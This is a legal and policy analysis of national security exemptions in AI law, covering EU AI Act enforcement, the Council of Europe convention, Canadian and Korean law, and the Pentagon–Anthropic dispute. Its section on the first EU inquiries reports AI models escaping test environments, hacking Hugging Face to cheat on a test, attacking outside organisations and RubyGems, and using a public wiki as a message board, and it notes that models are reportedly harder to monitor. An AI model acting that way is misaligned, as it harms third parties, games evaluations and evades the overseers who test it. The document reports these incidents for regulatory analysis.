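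If a French company trained a general-purpose model solely for France's foreign intelligence service and sold it to the service, that would look like a commercial supply on the EU market, and on the wording alone the duties would apply. The company could reply that it makes little sense to exclude a military system while regulating the model inside it. This argument is weak because neighbouring exclusions mention models and the military exclusion does not.

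The other, stronger reply is that the EU AI Act does not affect the member states' national security competences. The Commission would directly interfere with those competences if it demanded the weights of a model that an intelligence service had ordered for itself. The law is unsettled, but the Commission would probably lose such a dispute and has little reason to start one.

A defence ministry that trains its own model and keeps it in-house is in a simpler position, because it places nothing on the market. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers, so releasing a model to a single chosen commercial partner in the EU would probably bring it under the Act.

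The AI Office's authority thus depends more on a developer's sales policy than on the national security exemption. If companies began to reserve their most powerful models for their home governments, those models would fall outside the office's authority without anyone invoking Article 2(3). A security agency would then have a model that the European regulator did not, as the claim about exemptions predicts, but the exemption would not have caused this.

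### The first inquiries

Just before the Commission's powers took effect, two developers disclosed that they had lost control of models during tests. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment through an unpatched software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

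The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 providers at the end of August. According to Cornelißen, one set of requests covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the office informally. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report about it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. On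 11 September researchers published details of an attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Regnier told reporters the same day that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October the office sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in Dublin on 14 October that the office had "started enforcing these rules". She said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

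By late November the Commission was asking more specific questions, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, are becoming technically harder to monitor.

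Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some coverage had called the matter an investigation since October, but under the procedural rules, formal proceedings are a separate stage that can lead to a fine, and the Commission had not opened any. Once the Commission reaches preliminary findings, a company has at least 21 days to respond, so a fine is unlikely to come quickly.

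These inquiries suggest that civilian regulators do not stand aside once a model becomes strategically important. The models are among the world's most capable, and Euronews describes one of Anthropic's as having "disruptive cyber capabilities". The AI Office could question their developers without anyone first declaring a national security matter. But sending questions is the mildest of the Commission's powers. The Commission has not yet shown that it can make a reluctant developer give it access to a model, let alone take one off the market.

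### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", and both escapes happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise this question.

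The Commission can partly answer the companies' argument with Article 55. In the text published by Mishcon de Reya, the article requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading is strongest for a model that was already on sale. If OpenAI was selling Sol when the test ran, Sol was no longer a model "before" its release, and testing it again would not obviously restore the exception. For a model that no customer had yet received, the companies have the stronger argument.

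Unless the Commission's reading prevails, the AI Office may be unable to act until a model is launched, and this gap may be more serious than the national security exemption. A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone buys it, and a model that can break out of a laboratory is already dangerous at that stage. An intelligence service that wants early knowledge of a strategically decisive model will also look for it before launch.

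### Staff and access

Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes her as saying that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan says the unit that would do the evaluations had 36 people in late July. The two figures may differ because of when or how staff were counted, but either way the office has little more than one safety specialist for each of the 30-odd companies it wrote to in August.

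The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the model's developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it may also rule out some of the people who know the models best.

With so few staff, the office depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to be ready to move from asking questions to carrying out evaluations, removing models from the market and imposing fines, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check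 claims about computing power and test results independently. The Commission already has the powers to meet the first demand and need only decide to use them, but the second requires more people and money.

Access has also been slow. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency and a civilian body that supports the Commission, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By 10 September, ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The delay may be partly due to a US order in June that cut off foreign access, and partly to the Commission's lack of power to compel access before August.

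Even after that date, ENISA seems to have obtained the models by agreement. The Commission said in December that it had only sent the two companies information requests, which implies that it had not used Article 92 against them. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the Commission's July action plan on AI and cybersecurity as mostly recommendations and as dependent on negotiated access to US models such as Mythos. Negotiation can work well while a company wants good relations with Brussels, but it is a poor basis for supervising a company that does not, or one whose own government has told it to refuse.

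The Commission's legal powers might not help much in that last situation either. If the US banned foreign access to a model and the EU demanded its weights, the US developer would have to break one country's law, and the EU's fine of 3% of turnover may cost it less than the American penalty. Losing the whole EU market is a stronger threat, but if the Commission carried it out, European users would lose the model and the Commission would still not have examined it.

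The Commission also has no intelligence mandate. It can learn from a developer how a model behaved in a test, but it has no intelligence service to find out whether a hostile state has stolen the weights or what that state is doing with them. This is a serious handicap for deciding whether a model has shifted the balance of power between states. It matters less for the AI Act's purposes, since a regulator can judge a company's safeguards without secret sources.

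### Security agencies in the member states

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, before it evaluates a model. This gives national governments a formal say, but it does not give their intelligence services the power to start or stop an evaluation.

Those services may have tested Mythos 5 or OpenAI's models in 2026, bought access to them or warned their governments about them, but such work is usually secret. The Commission's inquiries therefore show that a civilian regulator used its powers under the AI Act, but not whether a security agency had acted earlier by other means. Article 55 does not resolve this either, because it requires companies to send incident reports to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities, but imposes no separate duty to inform an intelligence service.

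## The Council of Europe convention and the laws of Canada and South Korea

The EU's exclusion depends on the purpose for which someone sells or uses an AI system. The Council of Europe's AI convention, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act have similar exemptions but define them differently. The convention lets states exclude activities that protect national security. The Canadian bill excluded anything that certain officials controlled, and the Korean Act excludes defence and security systems that a presidential decree specifies. Of the three, only the Korean Act is in force. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

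### Article 3 of the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention binds states, which must then regulate their own authorities and companies. Article 3 sets the convention's scope and treats national security and national defence separately (Council of Europe, 2024).

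Under paragraph 2, a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. It may still choose to hold its intelligence services to the treaty's rules.

The option comes "with the understanding that" these activities are consistent with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. This phrase could be a condition, so that a state whose intelligence service used an AI system to violate human rights would lose the option and breach the AI treaty too. It could also be a reminder of duties the state already has under other treaties. The Explanatory Report, the drafters' commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, states that the activities must comply but does not settle what follows if they don't.

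The negotiating record might settle the question, but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that she asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents and learned that they are not public, including the positions of individual states. She treats the Explanatory Report as an aid to interpretation because, by its own terms, it is not authoritative.

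The Explanatory Report specifies that the exception covers companies as well as public agencies, but "only if and insofar as" their activities relate to national security. The treaty therefore still covers a dual-use system's other purposes, much as the EU AI Act does.

The treaty also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security interests "are not at stake". This condition gives governments considerable discretion, because the treaty does not define national security and a police inquiry into a bomb plot could be either covered or exempt. The Conference of the Parties, which monitors compliance, consists of the governments' own official representatives.

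Paragraph 4 excludes national defence from the treaty, and the exclusion is neither optional nor conditional. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. They added in the Explanatory Report that international law still covers military AI.

The two paragraphs can overlap. Some states place their signals intelligence agency inside the defence ministry. Such a state could avoid the condition in paragraph 2 by describing the agency's work as national defence, but it would gain little, because its human rights obligations do not depend on the AI treaty.

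### Companies under the treaty

Private companies develop most frontier models, so the treaty's rules on private actors matter more for civilian AI than its security clauses do. Under Article 3, a company that acts on behalf of a public authority, for example under a contract, is subject to the same rules as the authority. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that is consistent with the treaty's purpose.

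States can meet this obligation by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, these measures may be administrative or even voluntary. A government could therefore argue that a code of conduct for AI developers was enough.

Stoyanova shows that early drafts of the convention applied directly to AI activities by both public and private actors, and that the negotiators removed this direct application in the July 2023 draft. According to Babická and Giacomin in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, media reports named the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel as the states that wanted to leave the private sector out. The negotiating record is closed, so outsiders cannot check how much influence each state had.

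Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception to the exclusion could matter for models that escape during a test, where the EU AI Act's coverage is doubtful. If an escaped model broke into a hospital's patient records, for example, the test would have had the potential to interfere with people's privacy. The treaty would then oblige the state to address the risk, but it would not specify which authority should do so or give that authority any means of stopping the developer.

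### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database listed one in late October 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three required from member states, because the EU is not a member state.

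The convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not South Korea. No EU country had signed in its own name. Unless some do, the three required ratifications by Council of Europe member states will have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

Three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU, the only party so far, will apply the principles through its AI Act, so the treaty adds little to its existing rules on companies. Systems that the AI Act excludes for military or security reasons gain no new regulator.

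### The objection from the European Convention on Human Rights

Babická and Giacomin, writing as a legal adviser and an intern at the International Commission of Jurists, object that the security exemption is inconsistent with the older European Convention on Human Rights. That convention covers national security and allows a state to restrict rights such as privacy and free expression for security reasons only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights weighs the restriction against its aim. Babická and Giacomin concede that the Court has given governments more latitude in some cases than in others.

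They make a similar point about defence. The Council of Europe's statute places matters such as military spending, alliances and the conduct of operations outside its remit, but the organisation remains responsible for human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights has an article on suspending some of its guarantees in wartime, which would be pointless if the convention did not apply to war.

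The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report notes that many human rights treaties cover national security, so an activity that interferes with rights must still have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right and, where those treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. On this account, a person whom an intelligence service has wronged with an AI system has the same rights as before the AI treaty.

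The drafters are legally right, and the objection overstates the clause's scope. Babická and Giacomin quote the clause as covering the protection of "national interests", which would be far broader than the treaty's "national security interests". A new treaty can also impose duties in a narrower field than an older treaty without weakening the older one.

A Council of Europe summary of the AI convention lists duties to document AI systems, give the people affected enough information to challenge a decision, provide a way to complain, and assess risks repeatedly. A security service exempted by its government does not have to meet any of these duties. The people it targets still have a right to privacy, but they lack the documents that would help them prove a violation.

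The negotiators could have followed the human rights convention by applying the AI treaty to security services and requiring governments to justify each restriction. Under Article 3, a government only has to classify the activity as national security, and the burden of contesting that falls on someone who may not know the system exists.

The drafters' answer is also weaker outside Europe. The condition in paragraph 2 refers to "applicable" international law, meaning a state's existing obligations. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. They are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but no international court enforces it, so enforcement of the condition in those countries would depend mostly on domestic judges.

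### Canada's list of officials

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill reached a House of Commons committee in April 2023 and went no further before the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

Section 3 contained two exclusions. Subsection 1, as Deeth Williams Wall reproduces it, excluded federal government institutions as defined in the Privacy Act. These include the defence department and the intelligence agencies, so it already exempted the agencies themselves.

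Subsection 2 went further by exempting any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the Minister of National Defence, the Director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Chief of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The cabinet could have added the head of any other federal or provincial department or agency by regulation. It could have exempted the border agency's projects, for example, without going back to parliament.

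The main effect of subsection 2 was on private suppliers. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* quotes critics who warned that AI tools companies develop exclusively for national security agencies would escape "any regulation whatsoever". That is a fair reading for a tool that an agency commissions and supervises. It is less certain for an off-the-shelf product, because the director of an intelligence service does not control how a company designed a product before the service bought it. The company might have kept its design duties while the agency's use was exempt.

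Critics wanted changes beyond a narrower exemption. An open letter in the Canada Commons collection objected to the "absolute exemption" for technology under the security agencies' control and to leaving AI regulation entirely to the federal industry department, whose job is to promote the AI industry. According to OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, the Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, called the exemption "chilling" and criticised the lack of an independent AI commissioner. The package also called for an outright ban on uses such as facial recognition in public places.

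These demands depended on one another. A ban on public facial recognition would not have covered the intelligence services' suppliers unless parliament also changed section 3. Deleting the exemption without making other changes would have put those suppliers under an economic ministry with little experience of reviewing secret work. An independent regulator with security-cleared staff could have met both objections, but the bill did not provide for one.

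The bill would have let the minister responsible for the Act, in practice the industry minister, order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. "Harm" meant injury to individuals, damage to their property or their economic loss. This definition did not cover threats to Canada's strategic position, so neither the industry minister nor the defence minister could have used the Act to withdraw a model that posed only that kind of threat.

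### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies, including foreign ones whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. Article 4(2) exempts AI that is developed and used only for national defence or national security and is specified by presidential decree.

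South Korea's Act defines neither national defence nor national security. The government fills that gap by presidential decree, which goes through the cabinet and needs no vote in the National Assembly. The decree can narrow the exemption but cannot extend it to a system with civilian purposes. A later president can change the exemption by issuing a new decree.

The statute permits such a decree either to list exempt tasks or to let an agency designate its own systems. With a list, a court can check whether a system performs one of the tasks, such as guarding military networks. If an agency designates its own systems, its decision largely determines which are exempt, and the exemption works much as Canada's would have. The legislature therefore decided there should be an exemption but left most of its content to the executive.

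The sole-purpose test also leaves unclear whether commercial products that armies buy are exempt. The Korean text joins "developed" and "used" with a centred dot, which can mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", a general-purpose model that a company developed for the public could never qualify, even on a military network, because it was developed for other purposes. If it means "or", the army's use might be exempt on its own. The EU avoided this problem by dropping "developed" from its clause.

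Article 32 requires companies that train very large models to identify, assess and reduce safety risks over the model's whole life and report the results to the science ministry. The enforcement decree, which took effect on the same day as the Act, sets the threshold at 10^26 floating point operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The ministry, a civilian regulator, may investigate a suspected breach and order a company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. That sum is trivial for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold, so the ministry's influence over a frontier developer will come mainly from the order itself and the bad publicity of defying it.

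### Activity, agency or decree

| | Framework Convention | Canada's bill | South Korea's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What takes AI outside the rules | A link to protecting national security, or to national defence | Direction or control by a listed official | A sole defence or security purpose and a place in the decree |
| Who could widen the exemption | Each state, by reading "national security" broadly | The cabinet, by adding officials | The government, within the limits of the Act |
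| A model sold to both a bank and an intelligence service | Stays under the treaty for the bank | Stays under the Act for the bank | Probably stays under the Act |
| Who may restrict a civilian model | Whichever body the state chooses | The industry minister | The science minister |

An exemption based on activity suits dual-use systems best, because the same software can be exempt in one office and regulated in another. It is also the hardest to enforce, because no one can tell which rules apply without knowing what an agency is doing with a system, and security agencies rarely disclose that.

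Naming officials makes it clearer to companies whether they are exempt. A Canadian developer would have known whether it was working under the direction of the intelligence service, though perhaps not whether a looser partnership counted. But the exemption would have covered any system a named official controlled, whatever its purpose. A system for scheduling dental appointments on army bases would have been exempt if the defence minister controlled it, even though it has almost nothing to do with national security. Under the Framework Convention, a state would at least have to argue that such a system was a matter of national defence.

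A government can make a decree as precise as it wants and update it when the technology changes, which is an advantage in a field where the leading models change within months. However, the government that runs the security agencies then also decides how far to exempt them. South Korea's statute limits that discretion through the sole-purpose test, whereas the Canadian bill let the cabinet add officials to the exemption without any limit based on purpose.

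Few countries have had to decide on a national security exemption in a binding law on general-purpose AI. The survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues covers rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. It gives only indirect evidence of how common exemptions are, by showing how many rules they could apply to. Only 22% of the provisions found are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated.

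Where no such duty exists, an intelligence service does not need an exemption from it to work with a developer, so the absence of an exemption in a country's AI rules is poor evidence that civilian regulators control security uses there. Schwab and colleagues also found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A prohibition on use applies only once someone misuses a model, which is late if the model's capabilities alone could shift the balance of power.

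None of the three texts gives a security agency power over civilian AI. Canada's clause did not let the listed officials take control of a project. South Korea's president can decide which defence and security systems are exempt from the Act, but Article 4(2) does not authorise taking over a commercial model or blocking its release. The Framework Convention comes closest to leaving the matter open, because it calls on states to consider bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI without specifying which authority should impose them. A state could therefore assign the task by law to its intelligence service or its data protection office.

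## US national security systems and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has no general AI statute, and therefore no clause like the EU's or Canada's exempting military uses from one. It separates civilian from security uses through a definition in a law on the security of government computers. The definition classifies systems that federal agencies run and does not affect a company's sales to banks or hospitals. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed in early 2026 over how the armed forces could use its Claude models, no AI regulator had authority over the dispute. The two sides relied on contract terms, purchasing statutes and the Constitution.

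### What counts as a national security system

Under 44 U.S.C. 3552, a national security system is an information system that a federal agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses for intelligence, for cryptologic work related to national security, for command of military forces, or in equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. The definition also covers any system that is critical to a military or intelligence mission, unless it does routine office work such as payroll or personnel management, and any system that the government protects at all times under its rules for classified information.

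The definition can cover a model in one use but not in another. A Pentagon chatbot that answers questions about pay is normally an ordinary government system, but it becomes part of a national security system once it helps staff choose targets. The definition is narrower than Canada's proposed exemption, which would have covered anything under the defence minister's control. However, each agency applies the definition to the systems it runs, and classification alone is enough to meet it.

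The definition affects which AI is covered by the rules that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, sets for agencies' use of AI. The Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 excluded AI used as a component of a national security system. So does M-25-21, with which the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. For other systems, M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and keep it under human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

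These duties apply to a benefits office that uses a model to help decide disability claims, but not to an intelligence service that uses the same model to choose whom to watch. OMB instructs agencies, not companies, so the exclusion gives no one authority over the developer.

### Memorandum 11 and the rules it replaced

Presidents have issued their own directives for the excluded systems. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the memorandum's aims as leading the development of safe AI, using AI for national security and building international governance. A companion framework barred agencies from some uses, such as taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk checks for other sensitive uses. These rules resembled OMB's,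 which did not apply to national security systems.

President Trump ended that arrangement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a natural reading includes the framework. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says the old memorandum was replaced because it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

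Memorandum 11 tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several vendors. Its other main instructions are these:

- Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's assistants.
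- The defence secretary had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.
- OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had the same 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems. It should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

The memorandum also forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties "lip service". The surveillance clause adds little, since it forbids only what is already unlawful or unauthorised. If existing law permits an agency to buy location data on millions of Americans and have a model search it, the clause does not forbid it.

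Enforcement stays with the agencies that buy and use the technology. The defence secretary ends contracts for military systems, the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems, and other agency heads for their own. No outside regulator has a role, and the memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Anyone harmed by an exempt system would have to sue on another ground, such as the Constitution or a surveillance statute. The memorandum is public but provides for a classified annex, so outsiders cannot know how much of the policy is secret.

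None of this binds a developer that does not sell to the government. The memorandum offers help with protecting advanced models only to "willing" companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before the memorandum, also asks but does not require developers to let the government examine new models before release.

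### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

By the time of Memorandum 11, the Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic for months over how much control a supplier may keep. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

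Anthropic's usage policy for these customers was looser than its commercial one. It allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch the strike by itself.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording.

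Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude could not yet conduct it reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to use data about Americans in ways legislators had not foreseen, so in Anthropic's view a promise to obey existing law was not enough.

The Pentagon replied that it, not a supplier, decides how the country fights. It also considered the limits unnecessary because legislation and military policy already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, the article adds. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a vendor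 able to withhold access or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

That last argument is strong. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. No military would want to depend on such a call in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon's appeal to existing rules is weaker, because a supplier cannot be sure those rules will stay the same. Its main rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. In June, Memorandum 11 required him to update it.

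### From an ultimatum to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security and allowing the government to keep its products out of government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

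Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On its face, this would have cut off a cloud provider or a parts manufacturer even if its use of Claude had nothing to do with defence.

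The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that the talks had turned from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press, and a question one of its executives asked about Claude's use in a military operation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

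No one disputes that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and it would have been simpler to wind down its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way. Instead, it turned to a rarely used statute, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. It actually used two statutes, and Anthropic had to sue twice because each has its own route to court, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
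|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously alter, take data from or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
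| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result by December 2026 | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, rehearing requested |

### Why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington

Judge Rita Lin in California acted first, issuing a preliminary order on 26 March that suspended the measures but left the Pentagon free to switch AI suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

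Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law, which targets adversaries who subvert a system, and that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

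In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other exclusion while the case was pending. The court, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict. On 25 September, a panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

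In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit based its ruling against Anthropic on the broader wording of the 2018 law. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and the company could train similar restrictions into future versions. The law does not require a bad motive. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

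The two courts agree more than the results suggest. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was purely contractual. By then the government's lawyers had dropped the claim that the company could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might poison an update. The D.C. Circuit's majority also considered updates, reasoning that a military cannot use AI that never changes, so it will always need new versions from a company that decides how to train them. The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

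Lin and the D.C. Circuit differ sharply on how much evidence the government needs. Both statutes allow an exclusion only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. One such measure might have been to keep Claude out of weapons but leave it in office software. Lin found no evidence in the record that anyone had considered any less intrusive measure. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break to investigating every contractor's use of Claude.

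The courts also disagree about motive. In the D.C. Circuit's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. Lin found retaliation, but she was also reviewing Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are easier to explain as punishment than as caution about software. Her finding is therefore strongest for those two measures, which the D.C. Circuit did not review.

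Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception, which a supplier openly enforcing its contract does not commit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, agrees with her. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce vendors. The majority's literal reading is defensible, since Congress wrote "any person" and not "an adversary". But nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading each of them now meets much of the definition.

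Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

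### How far purchasing power reaches

The exclusion lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). It does not stop Anthropic from training a new model, releasing it or selling it to a bank, and a defence contractor may still use Claude to write advertisements for its civilian aircraft. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would have gone much further, and Lin held that no statute authorised it.

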